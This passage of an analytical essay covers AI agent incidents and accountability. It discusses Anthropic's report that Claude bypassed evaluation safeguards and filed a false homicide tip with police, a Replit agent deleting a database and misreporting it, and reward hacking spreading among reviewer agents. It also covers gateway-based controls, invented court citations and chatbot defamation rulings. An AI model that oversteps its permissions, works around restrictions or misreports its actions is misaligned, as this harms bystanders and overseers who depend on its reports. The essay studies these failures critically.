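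The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so the only safeguard that worked was the police's own. Nobody has explained why the filter caught it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September, 72 days after the event, and told the police nine days later. The department called the delay "unacceptable", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026).

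Anthropic ended the test process and added a validation step for future tests. It also suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations and built tools to detect and block such actions. The tools stopped every reported case when Anthropic tried them, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. That is encouraging, but a filter should catch the cases its designers already know about.

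Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) judges that this and similar cases had "minimal real-world impact". The company deserves some credit for finding the tip and publishing the story, since the police knew nothing about it until Anthropic told them. For the same reason, a slow investigation carried little risk for the company. If the tip had reached a detective, the consequences would have fallen on the police, the victim's family and perhaps an innocent person who lived on that street. In the earlier notation, *s* was close to zero until the company chose to disclose the incident. There have also been more serious containment failures. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic reached real-world systems during safety testing, and the European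 Commission plans to investigate both companies.

### Limits outside the agent

AWS chief executive Matt Garman proposed a remedy for such incidents in a November 2026 blog post. He wants engineers to build systems whose outcomes are "controlled regardless of what's running inside them", as quoted by Hindustan Times, so that the limits hold whether the model is brilliant, mediocre or badly trained.

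Garman's plan has four main layers. Each agent gets its own identity instead of an employee's login, so the company can see which agent did what and shut off just one. An agent's permissions are never wider than those of the person it works for, and are often narrower. The agent runs in isolation from other systems. Software outside the agent monitors its actions, so nobody has to rely on the agent's own report, which was false in Lemkin's case.

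In *Agent Safety is a Box*, AWS engineer Marc Brooker explains how isolation and permissions work together. The agent runs in a sealed environment whose only exit is a gateway. To act outside that environment, the agent must send a request through the gateway, where an ordinary program checks it against fixed rules. In his example, the rules allow one refund per order, up to the purchase price. A shop with 2,000 orders averaging $60 therefore cannot lose more than $120,000 in refunds, whatever a dishonest customer persuades the agent to attempt. Written instructions don't guarantee such a limit, because they can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden," as Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warn in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

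A gateway also avoids the main difficulty with checkers, because it only has to identify the type and size of the action the agent is attempting, without telling a right answer from a wrong one. It therefore lets through any error that stays within the rules. The shop's agent could refund all 2,000 orders to customers who had no complaint, and the gateway would approve each one.

Garman's layers would have helped more in some of the three incidents than in others. Narrower permissions would have saved Lemkin's database and probably prevented the December outage at AWS. They would not have helped with the bad advice from the old wiki, because a human engineer acted on it. The rule about the user's permissions would not have stopped the false tip, since any member of the public may fill in a police form. Isolation from live websites would have stopped the tip, and monitoring could have revealed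 it in hours instead of weeks.

AWS sells these layers. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that, days after the essay appeared, AWS launched a service that gives every agent a verifiable identity, along with other products for governing agents. When Amazon announced its gateway rules in December 2025, it quoted a customer who was "excited to get started" with them, which shows demand but not results. No independent study appears to have compared incident numbers before and after companies adopted such tools.

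An agent can't make a payment that a gateway refuses to pass on. But gateways still need trials, because people have to write the rules and assign the permissions, and nobody has measured how often they get them wrong. Amazon, which sells tools for configuring roles, attributed its own December outage to a wrongly configured role.

Garman doesn't offer this engineering as a substitute for law, writing that it "can and should be happening right now, alongside the policy conversations", as quoted in TechRadar's *Get the foundation right* (2026). The sales lend some support to Huang, since companies are buying protection that no statute requires, but they are mostly protecting themselves. A refund limit saves the shop's money, and a separate database saves the customer's records. A limit on what a company's agent may send to strangers costs about as much but mainly benefits the strangers, so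 companies have a weaker market incentive to install one.

### Random errors and wrong aims

Most reliability engineering assumes that parts fail by accident. If a valve sticks or a sensor gives a false reading, a second one takes over. Backups offer little protection against the failure many AI safety researchers worry about, in which an agent competently and consistently pursues an aim its makers did not intend.

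Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a study by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere, tried to measure which kind of failure is more common. They used a standard formula from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their own average. Error here is bias squared plus variance. Suppose a clinic needs 10 boxes of gloves. An agent that always orders 12 has a bias of 2 and no variance, so its error is 4. An agent that orders 8 half the time and 12 the other half has no bias but a variance of 4, so its error is also 4. Averaging several runs would move the second agent's order toward 10, but the first agent's would stay at 12. An agent that alternates between 11 and 13 has a bias of 2 and a variance of 1, so variance makes up a fifth of its error. The researchers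 call this share "error-incoherence".

They ran four models or model families from 2025 on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. The same pattern appeared when they compared longer and shorter runs on the same question, so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain it. Larger models made fewer errors overall, and their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but, if anything, more erratic on the hardest ones. The study adds to Rabanser and colleagues' work on how often an agent's results change between runs by measuring how much of the total error those changes account for.

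Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI may cause harm more often through unpredictable blunders, as in industrial accidents, than through steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This would be fairly good news for engineers, who have a century of experience with accidents. In one experiment, the researchers averaged up to 32 answers to the same question. Variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias did not change.

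They add that this remedy is impractical for most real-world actions, because nobody can reset the world between attempts. Lemkin could not have run the agent on his database five times and kept the majority result. A company can have several runs propose an action and vote before any of them carries it out, as the Towers of Hanoi system did, but the vote still fails when most runs make the same mistake.

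There are also reasons to doubt the larger conclusion. The models tested are more than a year old. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise simply because bias has fallen faster. It also doesn't measure how much harm each kind of error does, and a rare but consistent wrong aim could matter more than many random errors. The tasks had clear right answers, and the researchers believe their goals were well specified. The researchers expect that if developers train a model towards a badly chosen goal, bias could come to dominate as models improve.

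Kinne (2026) objects in *The Blind Spot in AI Safety* that a model can give steady answers and pass its tests while its output gradually becomes less accurate. Her company sells a method for detecting such drift. In the paper's terms, this would be bias if someone had the right answers to compare the output with. Her objection is strongest when nobody has those answers, as in much real work, because stable output then looks like good output.

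Permission limits work much better against random errors than against wrong aims. Suppose an agent could attempt 10,000 different harmful actions and a gateway blocks all but one. If the agent attempts one of these at random once in every 1,000 actions, it will hit the unblocked one about once in 10 million actions. An agent that responds to each refusal by trying a different harmful action will find it within 10,000 attempts, and a clever agent will find it much sooner. Garman accepts this and compares models to water, which will get into a basement through any crack, though it has no wish to.

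Current models already behave a little like this. In most of the cases Anthropic reported in October, Claude could not complete a task as given and worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Training that rewarded finishing the task is enough to produce this behavior, even if the agent has no larger plan. Anthropic says it is removing or repairing the training exercises that taught the habit. It also wants restricted access and continuous monitoring because, it says, training alone may not be sufficient.

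### Can anyone write the specification?

Engineers who build things that must work the first time, such as space probes, begin by specifying what each part has to do, under what conditions and within what margin of error. A bridge designer, for example, can state the load and wind speed that the bridge must withstand. Engineers then study each part until they understand why it should work, and test it under conditions as close as possible to those it will meet.

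Some AI safety researchers doubt that anyone could specify and test the behavior of the most ambitious agents in advance. Suppose an investor asks an agent to start a company and run it for ten years. Nobody can write down beforehand what it should do on a given day in the seventh year, and the investor wants the agent because it may think of a business nobody else has. Testing is also limited, because even if the agent behaves perfectly in a thousand small trials, running a company with real money and new inventions may be nothing like them.

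The usual reply, that engineers need only specify what the agent must never do, is a good one for simple prohibitions. Leveson's method of safety analysis takes roughly this approach. A gateway can enforce "Never write to the production database" because the rule is exact. "Never break the law" is too vague to enforce this way, because lawyers and judges disagree about what the law requires, and no program can check an action against all of it. As agents take on broader work, more of the rules that matter will be vague like this.

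Reliability engineering covers much of what AI agents do today, including refunds, bookings and software changes. It also covers some crude but important limits on more advanced agents, such as caps on their spending or the number of computers they can use. It doesn't yet include a way to show that an agent with wide freedom will use that freedom well.

### When agents copy one another

Companies increasingly run agents in teams, where one agent does the work and others review it. This depends on the reviewers not sharing the worker's faults. But a common cause can make agents fail in the same way even when they work separately, and agents that work together can also pick up faults from one another.

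Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, presents evidence that reward hacking can arise and spread in groups of agents. Reward hacking means cheating to get credit for a task without doing it, as when a programmer deletes a failing test.

Suppose a team has one worker and two reviewers, and each agent would cheat or approve a cheat 2% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all three fail together is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. If the worker still cheats 2% of the time but each reviewer, having seen the cheat, approves it half the time, the chance is 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.5%, more than 600 times higher. Real reviewers might resist more often, since their instructions tell them to look for faults. But a company that tested each agent separately would have measured only the 2% rate.

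Voting can't be relied on to correct these errors, because the agents go wrong together and in the same direction. Vaid also found that rejecting the first cheat gave little protection, so catching one agent is not enough if the others have seen what it did. A deployer can hide reviewers' verdicts from one another, or use an ordinary program that rejects work if any test is missing. Keeping the agents from seeing one another's shortcuts is harder, because sharing work is much of the reason for putting them in a team.

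## Invented citations in court filings

Opposing lawyers gain by finding mistakes in a brief, and a judge can fine a lawyer who misleads the court. An early case of confabulation in court filings was *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury suit against an airline, heard in New York. The claimant's lawyers said they used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them little access to federal cases. Their brief cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged these, the claimant's lawyers filed copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

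The programmer Simon Willison expected the publicity to "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake, but he later considered that assumption naive (Willison, 2025, *AI Hallucination Cases*).

### What the count shows

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps the main public list of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on material invented by AI, plus a few in which AI use was only alleged. The list had about 160 cases in July 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were American, according to an analysis by Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. In June 2026, when the list covered 35 countries, Canada came second with 173 cases, followed by Australia with 74 and Britain with 59, according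 to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

National lists use different definitions and have different totals. The barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) counts 100 British entries, including suspected and disputed ones, and attributes 64% of them to people without a lawyer and 18% to lawyers. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that a separate Canadian database had 284 decisions by 4 November, and that 83% of those examined involved people representing themselves.

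The pace of new cases may have levelled off. *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Ochsner) reported that Charlotin's list stood at 712 in December 2025, when he was finding five or six cases a day. The list has grown by about five a day since then, compared with about three a day in the second half of 2025. But Charlotin depends on other people to send him cases, and five a day may be as many as they find. American cases involving lawyers are still increasing, from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

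None of these numbers is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI. More people use chatbots each year, and judges and opponents now know to look for fakes, so the count would rise even if each user became more careful. The count also misses fakes that nobody noticed. There is no good baseline from before chatbots. Invented citations occasionally turned up then, and a commentary on Mondaq points out that nobody recorded how often lawyers cited cases they had not fully read.

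The count suggests that people without lawyers are at greater risk. They bring about 17% of American federal suits but make up 59% of the American entries, though the comparison is rough because the list also covers state courts. Their share of federal suits has risen from 11% in 2020. One paper attributes the rise to AI, but Georgetown Law argues that the paper's data cannot prove the cause. Writing with AI doesn't seem to help these people win. *The New Pro Se* (2026) finds that courts are more likely to dismiss complaints that show signs of AI drafting.

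### Fines, referrals and new rules

American penalties vary enormously, as these cases from Vaquill's analysis and National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) illustrate:

| Case | Penalty |
|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | $5,000 |
| *People v. Crabill* (2023) | Suspension for a year and a day, of which the lawyer served 90 days |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–26) | $110,204 |
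| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | $2,500 |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | $2,500 for each lawyer, and six months' suspension from that court |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* (2026) | The client lost the case by default, and the lawyer owed $38,878 in fees and costs |

Most cases end more mildly. Of the 587 American entries involving lawyers, only 158 include a payment (the median is $3,000) and 116 include a professional sanction. In Canada, about 77% of cases ended in a warning or no recorded penalty. Judges often punish lawyers more for covering up the mistake than for making it. In *Fletcher*, the court wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had been more forthcoming.

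In June 2025, the High Court in England gave judgment in *Ayinde* on two cases involving false citations. It said that when a lawyer puts a false citation before a court, referring the lawyer to their regulator is likely to be appropriate. Using AI is no defence, and the lawyer may also be in contempt of court. The solicitor and the barrister in the *Ayinde* case itself were both referred and faced a claim for the costs they had wasted.

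The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which oversees solicitors in England and Wales, received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, according to New Law Journal. It updated its supervision guidance on 12 June 2026, mainly because of a court ruling about unqualified staff, but also expanded it to cover AI. RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) explains that firms can't satisfy the guidance with a supervision structure that exists only on paper. The SRA issued a formal warning in August, *Misuse of AI* (2026), which tells solicitors to make sure that every case they cite is genuine, relevant and verifiable, and that it advances the argument. A supervisor who lets a false citation through may also have broken the rules.

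The SRA says it sets the standard and leaves firms to decide how to meet it. A firm may buy a citation checker, have a trainee look up every case, or ban the use of AI for research. This answers part of the complaint that regulators will require fixes at the wrong layer, since a rule about results can outlast several generations of software. But nothing in the rule ensures that a firm's method works.

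American courts have tried more specific rules. Some require people to disclose that they used AI. Texas has proposed requiring anyone who signs a filing to vouch that its citations and quotations are not fabricated, and the State Bar of California has proposed a duty to verify them. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) quotes an amendment to one state's court rules that requires filings to include a verification that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited". The federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit considered a certification rule and decided against it.

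A duty to verify citations looks more useful than a duty to disclose AI use. In autumn 2026 a senior Crown prosecutor cited a nonexistent precedent in the English High Court. According to the report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the Guardian understood that the citation came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. Someone who has only run a web search may honestly declare that they did not use AI. If the prosecutor had looked up the case, they would have found the mistake regardless of where the citation came from.

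### Do penalties deter?

The evidence on whether sanctions deter invented citations is discouraging, though weak. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) identified more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations, a number that has risen every year despite well-publicised sanctions. It quotes a judge who raised the penalty because "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct."

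Some people keep filing invented citations even under threat of sanctions. In *Flycatcher*, 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. The judge ordered him to explain, and his answer contained another false citation. While that matter was pending, he filed a further brief that cited an invented case. *Three Strikes and You're Out*, in National Law Review, reports that in another New York suit, the plaintiff's response to a request for sanctions over AI fabrications also contained invented citations.

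The databases include only people whom penalties failed to deter, not lawyers who read about *Mata* and started checking their citations. There is faint evidence that penalties have some effect. Liu and colleagues report that self-represented people's share of the cases has risen every year, and in Canada it went from 78% to 83% between March and November 2026. This may be because lawyers, who have a licence to lose, are more easily deterred, or because chatbots are spreading faster among people who cannot afford a lawyer.

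### Tools that retrieve real cases

Companies that sell legal research software responded with an engineering approach called retrieval. The software searches a database of real decisions for passages relevant to the question, then gives them to a language model and tells it to write an answer based on them, with citations. The lawyer can click on a citation and read the source. A model that works this way has much less occasion to invent a case.

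Magesh and colleagues at Stanford published the best-known test of such tools in 2025. They registered their method in advance, put legal questions to products from companies including LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and looked for answers that got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support them. The tools failed on 17% to 33% of queries, although vendors had marketed some as "hallucination-free" (Demir, 2026, *Commit or Abstain?*). An earlier study had found failure rates of at least 58% for general-purpose models, so retrieval helped a great deal, but not enough to justify the advertising. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because both the products and their underlying models have changed.

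Retrieval does much less to prevent citations of real cases that do not support the point. Suppose a lawyer asks whether a landlord must give 60 days' notice, and the software finds a real decision that mentions 60 days but concerns a shop lease. The citation will pass any check that the case exists, but the advice will still be wrong. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore argues that researchers should test whether an authority supports a claim in the right jurisdiction, at the right date and at the right stage of a case. By Demir's count, 933 of the 2,203 cases then on a public tracker involved a real authority cited for something it did not establish.

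Lawyers have got into trouble with specialist tools too. In April 2026 a federal appeals court, in the case of a lawyer who had used CoCounsel, a product from the legal database Westlaw, warned that the risk remains "even when new tools are sponsored by trusted legal technology providers." Of the 117 American entries involving lawyers that name a tool, roughly 30 to 40 name one made for lawyers. We can't tell from these counts whether such tools are as risky as ChatGPT, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each, and most entries name no tool.

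Demir's own experiment shows what can happen when a search fails to find the right case. He took 5,314 passages from American court opinions in which the judge cites an earlier case and says what it decided. He removed that description and asked models to pick the right one from five. For 1,670 passages, he replaced the right description among the choices with a similar one from another case. He added the option "none of these" for every passage.

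When the right answer was missing, six text-writing models still picked a wrong one 38% to 86% of the time. Jev, one of a new kind of model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so 30% of the time. But Jev also rejected 26% of the passages that did have a right answer, while the other six each rejected fewer than 8%. Over 100 such passages, Jev would make about two fewer wrong citations than the best of the six but lead to at least 12 more unnecessary searches by a lawyer. That may be worthwhile if a wrong citation costs thousands of dollars and a search takes a few minutes. Accepting an answer only when a model of each kind agreed halved the wrong citations. The six were mostly small, cheap models on low reasoning settings, so the best models of late 2026 would probably do better.

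### Software that checks citations

After a model writes a brief, another program can check it. Charlotin sells one, PelAIkan, which checks three documents a month for free, according to TinyApps' *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Liu and colleagues tested how well AI agents check briefs. They took 1,000 excerpts from real appeal briefs written before ChatGPT existed and planted errors in half of them. Some citations pointed to no case, or to a case with a different name. Others had a wrong page number, an altered quotation or a false account of what the court decided. The team also added 300 model-written descriptions of cases, most of them wrong.

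GPT-5, with access to a free collection of court opinions called CourtListener, found 84% of the errors, but only 41% of its warnings were right. Claude Code, running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, found 63% of the errors, and 76% of its warnings were right. For every 100 errors in the text, GPT-5 would therefore raise about 120 false alarms and Claude Code about 20. Most real briefs contain far fewer errors than these excerpts did, so a larger share of the warnings would be false. Clerks may then start to ignore them, like the emergency room nurses in Brandwine's comparison.

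Some of the errors came from gaps in the database, CourtListener. When a real case was missing from it, GPT-5 called the citation false 25% of the time, and a weaker Google model did so 66% of the time. GPT-5 found only 53% of the wrong page numbers, because the official page numbers for many decisions are available only through the commercial services Westlaw and LexisNexis. American court opinions are in the public domain, but the federal system charges by the page, and commercial searches can cost up to $100 each.

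Liu and colleagues therefore want free public access to case law. They cite Canada, where a non-profit database called CanLII offers judgments from every court, and where one tribunal remarked that checking a case takes only "a simple search on CanLII". Free access would surely help, but it doesn't seem to be enough. Canada has about an eighth of the US population, yet in June it had almost a sixth as many cases on Charlotin's list. Easy searching may raise Canada's count by helping judges catch fakes, but too many people still file without running the search.

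### Why people skip a cheap check

Many people without lawyers file invented citations because they don't know that AI can make up cases. ArentFox Schiff's *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts* reports that American judges have noted that this ignorance is common, and that a growing number of courts now warn people who represent themselves.

Unfamiliarity with AI is a poor explanation for such mistakes by professionals in 2026. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a lawyer who chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. The firm had trained more than 200 employees in using AI. When he learned that his brief contained invented quotations, he only deleted the quotation marks, which left its false descriptions of the cases in place. The court fined him $2,500. Even specialists in the technology make such mistakes. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) mentions a study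 that found invalid citations in 604 of 56,381 papers from leading AI and security conferences, though some of those may be ordinary slips.

Perhaps the penalties are too small to make checking worthwhile. Liu and colleagues used eight ChatGPT models released between 2023 and 2025 to draft legal documents, then checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% of the citations from the earliest models were fake, compared with 1.2% from the best 2024 version of GPT-4o and 6.6% from GPT-5.1. At 6.6%, a brief with ten citations has about a 49% chance of containing at least one fake, if the errors are independent.

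Suppose that looking up all ten citations takes half an hour, worth $150 of a lawyer's time. If a fake is discovered, the lawyer has about a 27% chance of paying something, typically $3,000, so the average is about $800. With a 49% chance of a fake in the brief, checking saves about $400 on average if every fake is discovered. Considering the fine alone, checking is worthwhile only if the chance of discovery is above about 38%. With the better model's rate of 1.2%, the chance of a fake in the brief falls to 12%, and the expected fine is less than $100 even if discovery is certain. A lawyer using a more accurate model therefore has less financial reason to check, and the remaining fakes are more likely to get through.

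But a referral to the regulator or press coverage can harm a lawyer far more than a fine, so half an hour of checking is obviously worth it. Lawyers who skip it are probably misjudging the risk or running out of time. Many of them tell judges that they were short of time.

The half hour is also only enough to check that the cases exist. Reading ten decisions to see whether they support the argument could take days, which may cancel out most of the time AI saved. The Mondaq commentary makes this point about human review in general, and adds that people look less critically at information that confirms what they hoped to find. An invented precedent is especially likely to pass such a review because it is correctly formatted and contains exactly what the lawyer wanted. This explanation is plausible, but the commentary offers no measurements to support it.

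Review failed in several ways in these cases. In Louisiana, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in a lawyer's first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented. The lawyer in *Flycatcher* put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. An opposing firm found errors in a filing by Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading American firm that advises OpenAI. Sullivan & Cromwell had AI policies, mandatory training and supervisory review, but its staff followed none of them for that filing, according to AI Briefing's *Legal Edition*.

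Opposing lawyers have been a fairly dependable check on invented citations, because they have a motive to look and gain nothing by trusting the author. Courts sometimes award them money for finding fakes, as in *Flycatcher*, where the $38,878 went to the lawyer who reported them. But no opponent checks a judge's own work until after it takes effect. A federal judge in Mississippi blocked a state law with an order that cited a non-existent decision, made-up passages of the statute and fictitious witnesses. The judge called the errors "clerical" and said that a law clerk had used AI. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that the appeals court took the case away from that judge in October 2026.

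### Where to put the check

A court's electronic filing system would be a sensible place for the simplest check. When someone uploads a brief, software could look up every citation and list those it cannot find, before the judge or the other side spends time on them. This would work even for filers who have never heard of confabulation, and no one could skip it to meet a deadline. The system should ask the filer about a missing case rather than reject the filing, since free databases lack many genuine decisions. It should also require a link to a trusted source, because a request for a copy of the decision would not have stopped the lawyers in *Mata*.

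Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes a study of 3,609 errors in court documents, of which 53% were invented cases and 20% were false quotations. Software is already good at finding both, and in Liu and colleagues' test GPT-5 caught 95% of the altered quotations. Another 26% of the errors misrepresented real cases. A person still has to read the decision to find these, and the threat of a penalty remains important for them.

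Developers could also build the lookup into the chatbot, so that it never shows a citation it hasn't found. But the penalties described here give developers little reason to do so, because courts impose them on whoever files the document. A fine raises the lawyer's *s*, in the notation of costs and harms, but leaves the developer's *s* close to zero unless the injured person also sues the developer.

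## False statements by chatbots, and who pays for them

Several people and companies have sued over false statements that chatbots made to or about them. Their suits test Huang's view that existing law already gives AI companies enough reason to be careful. The results so far are mixed, largely because judges disagree about how much a company's safeguards should count in its favour.

### A refund from Air Canada

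In November 2022, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not accept claims after travel, and the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, applied for the discount, and spent months trying to get it.

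In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal had to decide whether the airline had taken reasonable care to give customers accurate information. Air Canada denied responsibility for what its chatbot told people, which tribunal member Christopher Rivers called "a remarkable submission". He ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that customers don't have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

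The tribunal barely considered safeguards, because Air Canada did not tell it what kind of chatbot the airline used. The decision therefore gives other companies little idea of how much checking would have been enough. The conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the error may have come from a badly written script rather than a language model.

Moffatt was unusually persistent, and the decision came 15 months after the flights. If nine other customers had lost the same amount and given up, the airline would have paid only about an eighth of what all ten lost.

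### Warnings as a defence

OpenAI won the first American libel suit over a chatbot to be decided on the evidence. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint. The summary included a false claim that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of fraud and embezzlement. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia court dismissed the case without a trial.

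The court had to decide whether a reader would take ChatGPT's output as fact and whether OpenAI was at fault. Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025) explains that the court first considered how a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have understood the output. OpenAI's safeguards helped it on both questions. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, the court relied on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and found no negligence after an expert testified that the company "leads the AI industry" in trying to reduce such errors.

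*Walters* was a weak case because Riehl did not believe the accusation, but the court's reasoning would also protect companies in stronger cases. A warning costs almost nothing, so if it is a good defence, a company that wants to avoid damages will add one before it pays for a checker. Leading the industry is also a low standard if the whole industry does too little. In a 1932 case about tugboats that lost their barges in a storm, the American judge Learned Hand found the tugs unfit because they had no radios. Few tugs carried radios then, but he held that an entire trade can be too slow to adopt a useful device.

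Courts that do measure a company against its industry face difficult questions. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, lists some, including what the standards are and whether a company should have adopted a newer method that works better. The evidence needed to answer them is expensive, so even a weak suit can be costly to defend.

A Delaware case may clarify the limits of the warning defence. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, says that Google's AI invented a criminal record and an ex-wife for him and produced false accusations of sexual assault. Google does not argue that the statements are true. On 24 July 2026 Judge Meghan Adams allowed the suit to continue (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Conservative Commentator Robby Starbuck's Lawsuit Alleging Google AI Had Defamed Him*, 2026). Delaware law requires only that the alleged facts be conceivable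 at this stage, so the ruling gives little indication of who will win. Google argued that its warnings made it unreasonable to believe the output, but Adams declined to decide this before knowing which warnings the readers had seen.

Some of Starbuck's evidence is chatbot output. He says Google's AI told him that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google objected that he could not call its AI unreliable and then rely on it. The judge accepted that the figure was at least possible, but it looks like another confabulation, similar to the explanation Replit's agent gave Lemkin for deleting his database. Starbuck may need such evidence because American public figures must prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses Starbuck's attempt to prove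 Google's state of mind from its chatbot's statements.

Section 230, a US law, usually protects websites from liability for what their users write, but it probably won't help AI companies much. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) argues that the law protects a company that passes on someone else's accusation, but not one whose own program generates a new accusation.

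### Reasonable care in China

The Hangzhou Internet Court set out in more detail what it expects of a developer. In early 2025 a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions, and it gave him false information about a campus. When he corrected it, the chatbot insisted that it was right, promised him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he take the matter to the court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

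He lost in December 2025. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) summarises the reasoning. The court held that the promise did not bind the company, because an AI system is not a legal person and the company had not used it to make such promises. The court then applied a fault standard, under which the company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, rather than strict liability, under which it pays for the harm even if it was careful. It reasoned that a chatbot is a service without the stable, inspectable qualities of a product, and that strict liability would burden developers and hold back innovation.

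The judges said reasonable care requires a developer to review illegal or toxic content strictly, but not to guarantee that every ordinary answer is accurate, since nobody can check them all with current technology. The developer must tell users prominently that the output may be wrong, and give further warnings where their safety or property is at stake. It must also use the industry's standard methods to bring reliability up to the market average, and do more in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling. The company had displayed its warnings, completed the required government security assessments and produced evidence of several layers of safeguards. The court found this sufficient, and found that Liang had suffered no actual harm.

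This outcome is compatible with *Moffatt*. Air Canada's chatbot was answering a question about Air Canada, and a page on the airline's website had the right answer. A general-purpose chatbot gets questions about every campus in the country and everything else, so checking its answers costs far more.

Other Chinese claimants have had more success when a false statement damaged someone's reputation. OECD's *Chinese Courts Rule Against AI Platforms for Defamation and Copyright Infringement* (2026) describes a case in which Baidu's AI answers falsely stated that a lawyer had been sentenced to prison. The court found Baidu liable and ordered it to apologise. MLex's *Nanjing appeal court holds China AI provider liable for hallucinated defamation* (2026) reports that in June 2026 an appeal court in Nanjing also found a provider liable for false information about a person, but did not impose strict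 liability. MLex's summary doesn't name the provider, so this may be the same dispute.

*Navigating the ghosts in the machine* (Cai, October 2026) analyzes four cases (two Chinese, one American and one German) and concludes that courts increasingly hold providers responsible for managing the risk of hallucination. That fairly describes the courts' reasoning, but in two of the cases, *Walters* and the Hangzhou one, the provider paid nothing.

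### Google's search summaries in Germany

Google now shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above many of its search results. In January 2026, people who searched for a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam" saw a summary that began "Yes" and accused the publisher of dubious business practices. Google's autocomplete had suggested that search. The AI had confused the publisher with other companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that didn't mention the publisher.

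The publisher and a subsidiary asked for an injunction. German courts normally treat a search engine as a go-between that must act only after someone reports an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026 the Munich regional court held that this protection does not extend to AI summaries (LG München I, 2026). The judges treated the summary as Google's own statement, because the AI had written it in its own words and included claims that none of the linked pages contained. They added that the publisher would otherwise have nobody to sue, since the owners of those pages had never made the accusation.

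Google argued that users know they shouldn't trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges replied that a false statement is not lawful just because a reader could disprove it with more research. They added that the summaries would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link. Their reasoning is nearly the opposite of that in *Walters*.

The publisher didn't have to prove that Google had been careless, because German law allows an injunction without fault. The judges still said that Google could have compared the summary with the web pages it was based on, and had failed to do so even after the publisher complained. That check is much easier than finding out whether a business is honest. Even a crude program that looked for the publisher's name in the first cited article would have found a problem.

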